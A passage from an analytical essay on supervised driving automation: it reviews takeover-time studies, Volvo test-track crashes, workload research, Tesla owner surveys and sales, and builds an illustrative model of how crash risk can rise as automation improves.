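| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic, against none* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Takeover request, against none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second shorter |
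| Request by sound or vibration, against a visual one* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 117 feet farther before the driver takes over if she is holding a device, which is a strong reason to keep phones away from supervising drivers. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers do better on their second takeover than their first, which is worrying for owners of very reliable cars because they may never have had to take over before.

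The average of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how much time a carmaker should allow. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), written by two of the researchers, warns that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest. It describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so safety depends on the slowest drivers. Conditions that raised the average also tended to widen the spread between drivers, so they probably delay the slowest drivers more than the average driver.

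The figure also mostly reflects takeovers that the car requested. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request, and only 62 from supervised automation. Drivers who never react to a silent failure have no takeover time, so the averages leave them out. Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

### Why a fast first response can be a bad one

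Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with three seconds available took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers with seven seconds took 3.04 seconds. The second group may have spent the extra time looking in the mirrors or deciding which way to steer. A faster takeover isn't necessarily safer, because a driver who wrenches the wheel after one second may steer into the next lane without checking it.

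Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, says the analysis of 129 studies showed that drivers who have longer to take over do so more slowly but better. Martens and Zhang say that analysis measured only how long drivers took, not how well they took over. But Zhang and colleagues cite a review of eleven studies, by Radlmayr and Bengler, that also found that drivers with more time take over better. Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, suggested that ten seconds was adequate.

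The Chalmers experiments show that drivers can respond to a takeover request without yet paying full attention to the road. Everyone in Pipkorn's automated drives responded to the requests, but for up to 15 seconds afterward they paid less attention to the road ahead than people do in ordinary driving. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels a quarter of a mile in that time. Several drivers looked mainly away from the road both before and just after the request.

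Some of those glances away from the road ahead may have been useful mirror checks. Others went to the instrument display, and a complicated display could make the problem worse. A researcher who stopped timing when the driver switched off the automation would have recorded a successful takeover and missed a period when the driver was paying less attention than normal. Pipkorn concludes that designers of takeover requests should consider where drivers look as well as how quickly they switch the system off.

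### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether a supervising driver is safe as long as she keeps her eyes on the road. The researchers, all from Volvo Cars, recruited 106 of the company's employees, none of whom worked on automated driving or as test drivers. On a test track in Sweden, each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for half an hour at about 43 miles per hour. Special software kept the Volvo in its lane and at a steady distance from the car ahead, almost without fault.

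After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a stationary car. Participants then had about three seconds to avoid it. They could have seen the obstacle earlier, from a curve 14 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again.

In the first of three experiments, 30 people received a short instruction to supervise and no reminders. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, one gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically in this experiment, and only one person started steering before it did.

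The other 76 participants had more help, but their car did not brake for the obstacle or warn them about it. Sixteen read a two-page manual on their duty to supervise and intervene, and saw a message if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. The remaining sixty had similar reminders and about half an hour of training, including a video in which the car failed to detect an obstacle and the driver had to brake or steer. Thirty of these also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

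The reminders got drivers to watch the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, they looked ahead 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Holding the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the thirty people with hands-on reminders crashed, as did seven of the thirty without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) looked more closely at how these drivers responded and also found no benefit from having hands on the wheel.

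Most of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. Of the 16 in the trained group who crashed, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to do something. One thought that "it might handle this". Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while the others rated it at 3.8. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have overstated their trust to explain the crash, but the interviews also suggest that the drivers who crashed had trusted the car to act.

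When a supervising driver sees a bag in the road, she has to work out whether the car is about to avoid it before she works out how to avoid it herself. A person driving by hand has only the second problem. The natural way to find out what the car will do is to wait, and if she has only three seconds, waiting may use up the time she needs. A camera that tracks her eyes cannot distinguish this waiting from readiness to act. She therefore has to watch the road and also expect that the car may do nothing.

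Half an hour of nearly faultless driving seems to have outweighed the training. For the sixteen who had read the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did not correct it. Even after that mistake, five of the sixteen hit the garbage bag fifteen minutes later. MIT's Autopilot owners had far more frequent reminders of their car's limits.

Victor and colleagues may slightly understate how much it mattered where drivers looked. In the trained group, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. The drivers who crashed did see the obstacle, but some may have had less time to take it in.

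The 28 percent figure also can't be applied to real roads. The participants knew they were in an experiment, with researchers in the car and no other traffic. Some said that hitting the object probably would not have been dangerous. The participants also worked for the company that built the car, which may have increased their trust in it.

No group in these experiments drove the same course by hand, so some people might have crashed even without automation. A simulator study that did include manual driving, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that participants made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. In manual driving, most had acted ahead of the hazards. This supports the second step of the argument, that supervising makes people slower to deal with danger,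 though it doesn't show how often they would need to.

### The same event with a warning

Researchers at Chalmers and Volvo later ran a version of the test in which drivers did not have to supervise. The car prompted them to take over shortly before the obstacle came into view, and every driver took over and avoided it (Pipkorn, 2020, *The automation effect*). They handled the event about as well as they did after driving by hand, whether the automation had been on for a short or a longer time, though neither period exceeded about 15 minutes.

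People who were free to look away avoided the obstacle, while more than a quarter of those told to watch ran into it. The comparison is not exact, because these were separate experiments with drives of different lengths. But the difference makes sense, because a takeover request removes the doubt about who has to act, and that doubt had led drivers in the earlier tests to crash.

However, the researchers had placed the obstacle themselves, and a person was secretly playing the part of the automation, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The request to take over could therefore come before the driver, or a camera in the same position, had a clear view of the danger. A real car could warn this early about roadworks marked on its map. If a garbage bag fell off a truck a minute ago, the car would have to detect it first, and if it failed, the driver would get no warning. The experiment is strong evidence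 that early warnings work, but it doesn't measure how often a real system could give one.

### Eight expert drivers

In 2024, a Dutch team put eight driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in a simulated Level 3 car to help decide what a driving test for such cars should cover. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. Each assessor sat in the back of a modified Renault, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road live, while a hidden professional drove. The simulated system worked in traffic jams at up to 37 miles per hour, and the assessors were free to look away while it was on. They spoke their thoughts aloud throughout the drive.

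The main part of the drive lasted 73 minutes on average. Across the eight drives, the experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take control. The assessors also took control 43 times without a request, often because the system drove too slowly or left such a large gap that they expected to annoy other drivers.

When a takeover request came, the assessors checked their mirrors and looked for its cause. Some could not find one and wondered what they had missed. A real driver could lose seconds this way. Including the reason in the request would help with the third stage of a takeover, working out what is happening.

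The assessors kept supervising the car even though they did not have to, with a few exceptions such as a quick look at a phone. One said that driving "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for them. An owner with the same attitude would gain very little free time from conditional automation.

Ordinary owners may well behave differently. Assessors watch traffic for a living, and one attributed this continued alertness to professional habit. Thinking aloud probably also kept them attentive, as did the requests, which came about every seven minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes, then checked its quotations against the recordings. Other models produced similar themes, but more participants might have raised new ones.

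The takeovers were also incomplete. An assessor took control by pressing two buttons, but the hidden driver kept steering. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the last stages of a takeover, when a driver has to brake or steer and then steady the car. It is more useful as a description of what experts consider good practice, which is what a testing organisation needs.

### Lost awareness and fading skill

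The assessors' habit of checking mirrors helps preserve *situation awareness*, a driver's current knowledge of what is around her, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Pipkorn's 2020 thesis cites Endsley and Kiris (1995), among others, for the idea that people who passively monitor automation fall "out of the loop" and lose both awareness of the system and manual skill. Bainbridge had already described both problems in plant operators.

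A driver loses and regains awareness much faster than skill. Our commuter could lose track of the traffic behind her within a minute. If the car then alerted her to take over and she swerved left, she might hit a motorcycle she would have known about had she been driving. Looking around for a few seconds could restore her awareness, if she had the time. Her skill would fade over months or years, and she would need practice to recover it.

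The evidence for lost awareness is fairly good. Onnasch and colleagues, whom Victor and colleagues cite, did a meta-analysis of 18 studies from process control, supervisory control and aviation. More automation improved routine performance, but operators became less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something went wrong. The late responses in simulated supervised driving fit this pattern, though a driver can also respond late because she expects the car to act.

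The evidence that drivers lose skill is much weaker. Takeover experiments usually last minutes or hours, so they cannot measure a decline over years. Bazilinskyy and colleagues still consider it an open question whether long use of Level 3 systems erodes drivers' skill, and suggest that drivers might need periodic practice.

Concerns about skill loss in pilots and plant operators do not apply directly to drivers, because most people with supervised automation still drive by hand a good deal. The owners in MIT's study drove about 65 percent of their miles without Autopilot, which gave them plenty of practice at ordinary steering and braking. They got little practice at emergency swerves, but few drivers get much in any car. Skill loss would be a more serious concern for someone whose car handled nearly every mile but who still had to take over in an emergency.

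## What a supervising driver gains and gives up

The owners in MIT's study chose to use Autopilot for about a third of their miles, so they presumably found supervising it better than driving on some roads and worse on others. If the strong claim is about drivers' experience of a trip, it depends on what they gain and lose by letting the car drive.

A person who drives controls every manoeuvre and knows what the car will do next because she decides it. Driving also keeps her occupied, and some people enjoy it. A passenger gets time and rest instead. A supervising driver gets some of the benefits of each.

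| | Driving | Supervising | Being driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over each manoeuvre | Yes | Only by overriding the car | No |
| Knowing what the car will do next | Yes | Partly | No, but she doesn't need to |
| Something to do | Yes | Very little | Whatever she likes |
| Pleasure in driving | For some people | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Rest for hands and feet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rest for the mind | No | Partly | Yes |
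| Free time | No | No | Yes |

A supervising driver gives up predictability, which is easy to overlook. She can be surprised by her own car, not only by other road users as in an ordinary car.

### A one-hour trip in numbers

Suppose our commuter has to make a one-hour trip. Count driving it herself as zero, and score the alternatives by how much better or worse they make the hour for her. These scores are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

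- Relief from steering and speed control is worth +3.
- The effort of watching costs 2.
- Each surprise intervention, when she suddenly has to correct the car, costs 1.
- A free hour is worth +10.

| One-hour trip | Relief | Watching | Surprises | Free hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervising, six interventions | +3 | −2 | −6 | 0 | −5 |
| Supervising, one intervention | +3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
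| Supervising, one intervention per hundred trips | +3 | −2 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.99 |
| After release | +3 | 0 | 0 | +10 | +13 |

With one surprise per trip, she breaks even. If engineers then make surprises a hundred times rarer, she gains only 0.99. She gains another 12.01 if she is released from supervising, mostly because she gets the hour to herself and partly because she can stop watching.

The same calculation works with any scores. If *r* is the relief, *w* the effort of watching, *s* how bad each surprise is, *n* the number of surprises per trip, and *t* the value of the free hour, then a supervised trip is worth *r* − *w* − *sn* and a trip after release is worth *r* + *t*. Supervising can never be worth more than *r* − *w*, which is 1 in this example, however rarely the car errs. The strong claim holds only if watching and surprises together outweigh the relief, so that *w* + *sn* is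 greater than *r*. If watching alone outweighs the relief, supervising is worse than driving even in a car that never makes a mistake.

The weak claim requires much less to be true. In the example, a nearly perfect supervised car gives the driver about 8 percent of what she would get from release. That share varies by driver. Someone who gets carsick when she reads, and whose shoulders ache after an hour at the wheel, might value the relief at 6 and the free hour at 2. Supervision would then be worth up to 4 and release 8, so she could get half the benefit before release, which makes the weak claim doubtful for her.

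The free hour has the highest score because most people would rather have their time to themselves. Economists measure this with the *value of travel time*, the amount a person would pay to shorten a trip. Someone who can work or sleep on the way has less reason to pay for a shorter trip. Hardman (2020), in *Travel Behavior Changes Among Users of Partially Automated Vehicles*, summarises predictions that people in driverless cars will value their travel time less, and so travel farther and more often. One study he cites, by Harb and colleagues, used chauffeur-driven cars to imitate driverless ones and found that mileage could rise by 4 to 341 percent. This range is too wide to settle whether a free hour should score 5 or 20. Some of the extra miles would also come from owners sending empty cars on errands, which doesn't depend on how pleasant the ride is.

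The example leaves out crashes because it concerns only how the driver experiences the trip. It also assumes that she has to supervise the car for the whole hour. A real owner can switch the system off, so on a trip where supervising would score −5, she can drive herself and score zero. The system is therefore unlikely to make her trips less pleasant overall, unless she misjudges when to use it or feels obliged to use it because she paid for it. So the strong claim about experience is harder to defend for the car as a whole than for a particular hour of supervision.

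### How much relief the car gives

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) is the best summary of the laboratory evidence. It combines 32 studies in which people drove and then rated how demanding it had been, and converts their ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 when the car both steered and controlled its speed. All fifteen studies that compared this last condition with manual driving found it less demanding.

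These ratings cover the whole drive, so they should already include the effort of watching. The fall of about 21 points therefore supports the claim that *r* is greater than *w*, but less strongly than it first appears. De Winter and colleagues describe highly automated driving as a system that the driver doesn't have to watch all the time, which is closer to conditional automation. If participants felt free to look away, their ratings reflect some of the benefit of release.

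Many participants did look away. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues that the review describes, people watched a DVD for 32.5 percent of the time when the car drove, compared with 2.6 percent when they drove themselves. On a Japanese test track, Omae and colleagues warned 30 people that the steering might fail and that they would have to step in. Eight fell asleep anyway. Others read, used their phones or leaned out of the window, saying that the task was boring and they had nothing to do. They would probably have rated the workload as low, but a low rating doesn't mean they enjoyed the ride.

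Adaptive cruise control is a cleaner test because the driver still steers, so she has to look at the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds or so. Her workload fell by only about 5 points in the review, but this relief can't come from having stopped watching. The benefit may be larger on a familiar road. Nowakowski and colleagues studied people commuting to work in a real car and measured workload on a different scale. It averaged 34 percent when people drove manually and 14 percent with adaptive cruise control.

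The relief also seems to grow on longer trips. Saxby and colleagues found no difference in workload between manual and automated driving after ten minutes, but after fifty minutes the automated drive was considerably less demanding because manual driving had become more tiring. The sessions in the review averaged an hour and none exceeded three, so they don't show what happens on a full day's drive.

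These results seem to conflict with those of Greenlee and colleagues, whose participants found supervising demanding and distressing. The difference is probably that Greenlee's participants had to watch constantly for hazards, while most of those in the review did not. If so, the strain of supervising would depend mainly on how thoroughly the driver watches, and a driver who barely watches would hardly notice it.

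Unreliable automation can also be unpleasant even when it is less work than driving. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants found automated speed control more frustrating than manual control, although imperfect automation reduced the mental and physical demands on them.

### Why owners switch it off

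Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*. Most had used both standard Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways, and FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving that also worked on other roads. Users gave tiredness, frustration and embarrassment as reasons for switching off FSD Beta, but not for switching off Autopilot.

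The most direct evidence for the strong claim about experience is that some drivers switched FSD Beta off because they were tired. One preferred to drive home manually at the end of the day rather than wonder whether the car would slow down in the middle of an intersection. Tired drivers have the most to gain from relief, so if they choose to steer, they must find watching harder than driving.

Another owner thought FSD Beta was annoying rather than unsafe, and said, "I don't want to babysit the car, so I'd rather just drive myself." Yet the same person used Autopilot on freeways so as not to worry about driving. This owner also doubted that FSD Beta could run for more than ten minutes before the driver had to switch it off, which would mean at least six interventions an hour. Such a trip scores −5 in the worked example. Other owners reported worse performance. One managed about a kilometre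 at best, and another a quarter of a mile.

Sudden braking for no visible reason, which owners call *phantom braking*, put people off both systems. One driver's car braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on an interstate in perfect weather, and a car behind nearly hit it. The driver didn't use the system for the next month. This suggests that a single bad surprise can do far more harm than the one unit assumed in the example. It can also make watching harder afterwards. An owner whose car had braked hard on an empty desert road concluded that it could do so at any time, so a driver always has to be ready.

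Interventions are much less unpleasant when the driver plans them. Many owners took over before the car had done anything wrong, for instance before a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, because they did not want to risk it accelerating too late. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. Because disengagement counts include planned interventions, they overstate how often the car surprises the driver.

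Some drawbacks were social. One owner's car signalled to change lanes, another driver made room, and the car stayed in its lane. The owner felt like the worst driver on the road and wanted a bumper sticker that blamed a student driver. Others switched the system off because their passengers were uncomfortable or they expected to anger drivers behind them. The attention monitoring also annoyed some owners. One complained, "I didn't buy a car to get a strike out," after receiving two of the five warnings the system allowed.

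Better software could prevent most of these problems, but some owners switched the system off because they liked driving. They wanted to accelerate hard from a traffic light or take a winding mountain road themselves. At those times, giving up the driving is a loss to them rather than the relief assumed in the example, so supervising would be worse than driving even if the car were perfect.

The interviews are strongly biased towards complaints, because Nordhoff and De Winter asked people why they turned the system off. They also recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91 percent of interviewees were men and 30 percent were engineers. Such enthusiasts may put up with more than ordinary owners, which makes their frustration stronger evidence of a problem, but the interviews don't measure how often a normal trip goes badly.

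In 2021, the IIHS surveyed 604 American owners of cars with partial driving automation, about 200 for each of three systems (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*). Forty-eight percent of Tesla Autopilot users said the car had at some point done something unexpected that forced them to intervene suddenly, compared with 25 percent of General Motors' Super Cruise users and 23 percent of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users.

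So about half of the Autopilot users could not recall any such event, although 59 percent of the group had owned their car for more than two years. They may have forgotten minor ones. Even so, surprises seem to have been much rarer for them than for the people testing FSD Beta, and much rarer than the "tricky situations" in MIT's study, most of which drivers had anticipated. For many of these owners, a typical trip would be closer to the example with one surprise in a hundred trips than to the one with six in an hour. The strong claim fits early FSD Beta on city streets fairly well, but the established systems on highways poorly.

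### Owners who drive more

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have produced the best evidence against the strong claim about experience. In the 2020 study, Hardman interviewed 36 Tesla owners in Northern California for about an hour each. He waited until well into each interview to mention Autopilot, to see whether the owners would bring it up themselves. They said they had not bought their cars for Autopilot and had discovered its benefits only by using it, so they were less likely to be praising it to justify having paid for it.

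The owners said Autopilot made driving less stressful and tiring and made them feel safer. It helped most on long trips and in stop-and-go traffic. Some had started taking more trips, driving where they would once have flown, and putting up with traffic they used to avoid.

Even a driver who watches carefully can get real relief from self-driving in stop-and-go traffic. The car takes over a task she didn't enjoy, moving her foot between the pedals every few seconds to gain a few yards. She may also find watching less stressful there, because mistakes at walking pace are less frightening than mistakes at 70 miles per hour.

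After the interviews, Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn surveyed Californians who owned electric cars with supervised automation (*Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled*, 2021).

| Response | Tesla Autopilot users | Users of other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Makes more long-distance trips because of the automation | 36% | 21% |
| Would try to avoid congestion without the automation | 40% | 27% |

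They also estimated that Tesla owners with Autopilot drove 4,888 more miles a year than comparable Tesla owners without it. At 60 miles per hour, that is about 81 extra hours in the car. Few people would choose to spend that time if they found supervising worse than driving and could not take the wheel instead.

The extra miles may have other causes. Hardman's interviewees also drove more because electricity was cheap, and some could charge their cars for free. Axios' *How partially automated vehicles could lead to more driving* (2018) also questioned early mileage figures for Teslas, because people who already drove a lot might be more likely to buy one, or people who drove more might become more comfortable with Autopilot and use it more.

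Cheap electricity probably doesn't explain the 4,888 miles, since the owners without Autopilot also had electric Teslas. It is harder to tell whether Autopilot led people to drive more or people who drove more chose Autopilot. Hardman and colleagues used a statistical method intended to isolate the effect of the automation, but they could not assign Autopilot to owners at random. SSTI's *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (2022) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in Austin, Texas, that gives some reason to believe their result. People who were attracted to automated features tended to drive less than others, but the features then increased their driving by more than that difference. If that is also true of Tesla owners, simply comparing those with and without Autopilot would understate the effect of automation.

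This evidence convinces me that the strong claim is wrong as a generalization about drivers' experience. Many owners supervise because they prefer it to driving, and they say it leaves them less tired. This is compatible with the stress that FSD Beta users described, because drivers tend to use a system where it works well and drive by hand where it doesn't. The comfort owners report therefore comes mostly from supervising where the system works well, and they would probably enjoy it less if they had to supervise everywhere.

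Hardman's results are also some evidence against the weak claim. Researchers had identified seventeen reasons why driverless cars would increase travel, and he found that eleven of them already applied to Autopilot users. But the count doesn't measure how much each reason is worth. Less tiring trips and the ability to do something other than drive may each count as one reason, but they could differ greatly in value.

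### What buyers pay for

Sales also indicate how much drivers value supervised self-driving. At the end of 2025, Tesla reported 1.1 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, about 12 percent of all the cars it had sold, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. Tesla counted them all as subscriptions, although 70 percent of these customers had bought the software outright. The Next Web's *Tesla’s self-driving software is selling faster than ever* reports that by the middle of 2026 the total was nearly 1.5 million, and 55 percent of Tesla's North American customers were taking the software with a new car.

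In the third quarter of 2026, the total reached 1.74 million, 67 percent more than a year earlier, and the share of new North American cars with the software passed 75 percent. These figures come from Tesla's quarterly report, as summarised in Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026). The total still includes outright purchases but not free trials, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%* (2026). Tesla had delivered about 10 million cars by then, so roughly one in six had the software. Many of the others are in countries where Tesla cannot yet offer it.

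If everyone found supervision worse than driving, it would be hard to explain why so many of these customers pay for a system they have to supervise. However, the price is low enough that even a small benefit would justify it. In the United States, a subscription costs $99 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). Our commuter spends forty minutes in the car each way. Over twenty workdays a month, that comes to nearly 27 hours, so the software costs her about $3.70 an hour. She would pay that for modest relief, and might pay much more to have the hour free. High sales are therefore compatible with the weak claim.

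Some buyers may also be paying for unsupervised driving before it arrives. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla has promised to bring it to customers' cars next year. Someone who bought the software outright could have been betting on such a promise. A monthly subscriber has less reason to, because she can wait and subscribe once the promise comes true. Teslarati reports that more than half of paying customers now subscribe monthly, which is better evidence that people value the supervised product than the total number of paying customers is. However, part of the shift to subscriptions happened because Tesla stopped selling the software outright in most markets earlier in 2026.

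The sales figures have other weaknesses as evidence of satisfaction. The 75 percent figure counts people who took the software with a new car, and some of them may cancel after a few months. Tesla also has an unusual interest in the total, since Electrek notes that Elon Musk's pay as chief executive depends partly on it. And a customer can be satisfied with the software because she uses it in a way Tesla forbids.

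### Comfort from help, or from not watching

An owner who reports a restful trip may have watched the road throughout and enjoyed not having to steer, or she may have rested because she stopped watching. In either case she would tell an interviewer that the car makes driving less tiring, but she supervised the car only in the first. ITS-Davis, where Hardman did his research, reports in its summary of the interviews that several owners admitted to multitasking at the wheel.

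A large share of users seem comfortable not watching the road. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53 percent of drivers with Super Cruise felt comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 42 percent of those with Autopilot and 12 percent of those with ProPILOT Assist. The survey asked whether they ever felt comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch what was happening on the road, and most who said yes had flowing highway traffic in mind. All three systems require the driver to watch the road, though Super Cruise lets her take her hands off the wheel.

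The answers about behaviour are more useful than those about comfort, because drivers who feel comfortable not watching may still watch. Mueller and colleagues asked the same drivers what they did at least sometimes, both with the system on and with it off.

| At least sometimes | Super Cruise, on / off | Autopilot, on / off | ProPILOT Assist, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a phone | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
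| Look away for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |
| Read a book, magazine or newspaper | 3% / 3% | 18% / 5% | 6% / 4% |

People text in ordinary cars too, but these drivers reported texting much more often when the car was steering. Sixty percent of Super Cruise users thought it was safe to text with the system on, compared with 2 percent with it off.

The answers aren't entirely reliable. Six percent of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept at the wheel with the system *off*, which suggests that a few people misread the question or answered carelessly. Super Cruise owners were also older, while Autopilot owners were younger and mostly male, and Mueller and colleagues could not separate these differences from the effects of design. IIHS adds that advertising may have played a part, since commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to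 a song. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference in texting.

In the worked example, a driver who stops watching no longer loses the 2 units deducted for watching. If she also spends half the hour on her phone, she might gain 5 of the 10 units for free time. Her trip would score about +8, compared with +0.99 for a driver who supervises properly. She gets more than half the benefit of release by looking away, but the car still needs her to watch it. The score leaves out the added danger, which she may not notice until the car makes a mistake.

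This could explain why supervised cars are popular even though proper supervision offers so little, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Adaptive cruise control reduces workload for people who still have to steer, and even among Autopilot users, most did not say they were comfortable not watching the road. In the Davis survey, a fifth of drivers with systems other than Autopilot took more long trips because of the automation. Those systems included ProPILOT Assist, whose users were much less inclined to stop watching.

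To find out how much of the comfort comes from not watching, researchers would have to record where owners look over several weeks and ask them after each trip how tired they feel. If the drivers who watched the road were as rested as the others, the comfort would come from the car's help. If only the drivers who looked away were rested, the weak claim would be right about supervision, and owners would be getting something close to release from driving, at their own risk.

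Looking away may not be the main attraction of these systems, because few drivers seem to resent being reminded to pay attention. Only about a fifth of those who had received reminders found them even somewhat annoying, and most drivers in the survey thought such reminders helped. But the reminders may not have done much to stop drivers from looking away. Of the Super Cruise users who were doing something else when a reminder came, 7 percent said reminders had led them to do such things less often, and 10 percent said they now did them more often.

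## How total risk can rise while the automation improves

A driver who texts while her car steers will crash only if the car makes a dangerous error and she fails to correct it. The first part depends on *f*, the rate per mile of *hazardous failures*, meaning errors by the automation that would end in a crash if nobody intervened. The second depends on *m*, her *miss probability*, the chance that she does not correct such a failure in time. A wrong correction counts as a miss if the car still crashes. Multiplying the two gives *R*, the crash rate of the car and its supervisor together:

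*R* = *f* × *m*

If the car has a hazardous failure every 1,000 miles and she misses one in 50, they crash once every 50,000 miles on average.

Better software lowers *f*. If the driver stayed as watchful as before, *R* would fall by the same factor. But *m* probably rises as the car improves, because a driver checks a reliable car less. Suppose *f* falls from *f*₁ to *f*₂ while *m* rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂. Total risk rises if *f*₂*m*₂ is greater than *f*₁*m*₁. Dividing both sides by *f*₂*m*₁ gives the condition

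*m*₂ / *m*₁ > *f*₁ / *f*₂

The crash rate rises only if *m* grows by a larger factor than *f* shrinks. Suppose an update makes hazardous failures ten times rarer. If the driver used to miss 2 percent of them and now misses 10 percent, *m* has grown fivefold and the crash rate halves. If she now misses 30 percent, *m* has grown fifteenfold and the crash rate rises by half. She supervises much less reliably in both cases, so evidence of complacency alone doesn't show that drivers are in more danger.

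### Three illustrative cars

The failure rates and miss probabilities in this table are invented. The last row is the human baseline *h*, the American average of roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles.

| Car | *f* | *m* | Hazardous failures per 10 million miles | Crashes per 10 million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1 million |
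| Good | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 200,000 |
| Excellent | 1 per million miles | 1 in 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 million |
| Driven by hand | | | | 20 | 500,000 |

The good car fails a hundred times less often than the crude one, but its driver is five hundred times more likely to miss a failure, so it crashes five times as often. That is two and a half times the rate for people driving unaided. The excellent car fails a hundred times less often than the good one, while the driver's chance of missing a failure, *m*, grows only tenfold, so its crash rate is a tenth of the good car's.

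At 10,000 miles a year, the owner of the good car would crash about once in twenty years, compared with once in fifty if she drove by hand. Crashes are rare enough at both rates that the difference is hard to notice from personal experience, and she could go a decade believing the car had made her safer.

The rise in risk depends heavily on how well people supervise the crude car. If they missed 1 failure in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the crude car would crash every 100,000 miles and be the most dangerous of the three. Each improvement would then make the driver safer, although the good car would still be worse than driving by hand. In that case, *R* would exceed *h* without ever rising. *R* could also rise from one crash per 5 million miles to one per 2 million and still not exceed *h*. The strong claim about safety, that supervising is more dangerous than driving, requires *R* to exceed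 *h*. Norman's warning that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete requires *R* to rise at some point as the car improves.

Someone who drives the crude car 10,000 miles a year has to correct a hundred hazardous failures. If she missed 1 in 100, she would crash about once a year, and would presumably stop using the system or lose her insurance. Anyone who keeps using a car this bad must therefore be missing far fewer. This makes a very low *m* believable for crude cars, though it doesn't establish a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, which may sound impossible for a human.

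The comparison with *h* also depends on which crashes count. If both counts include unreported crashes, the good car ties with a person driving by hand, because TechSpot puts the human rate at about one per 200,000 miles on that basis. But comparing *R* with all of *h* makes the supervised car look safer than it is. *R* covers only crashes that begin with an error by the automation, while *h* includes crashes that other road users cause, such as rear-end collisions at traffic lights, which could happen even to a car that never made a mistake.

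*R* also gives a dented bumper the same weight as a fatal collision. If the failures that drivers miss tend to happen at high speed, deaths could rise even as the number of crashes falls, which is close to what Norman feared.

### Where the danger has to end

The driver can miss at most all of the failures, so *m* never exceeds 1 and *R* never exceeds *f*. The dangerous stretch therefore ends, at the latest, when the car's own failure rate *f* falls to *h*. From then on, even if the driver sleeps through every trip, the risk is no higher than if she drove unaided. The stretch ends sooner if she catches some of the failures, because *R* equals *h* when *m* equals *h* / *f*, the largest share of failures she can miss without raising *R* above *h*.

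| Hazardous failures | Share she can miss and still match *h* |
|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 500 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 in 5 |
| 1 per 500,000 miles | All of them |

When the Volvo did not brake for the obstacle, 28 percent of drivers hit it. If drivers on real roads missed the same share of hazardous failures, a car would have to go 140,000 miles between such failures before the car and driver together were as safe as a driver without automation.

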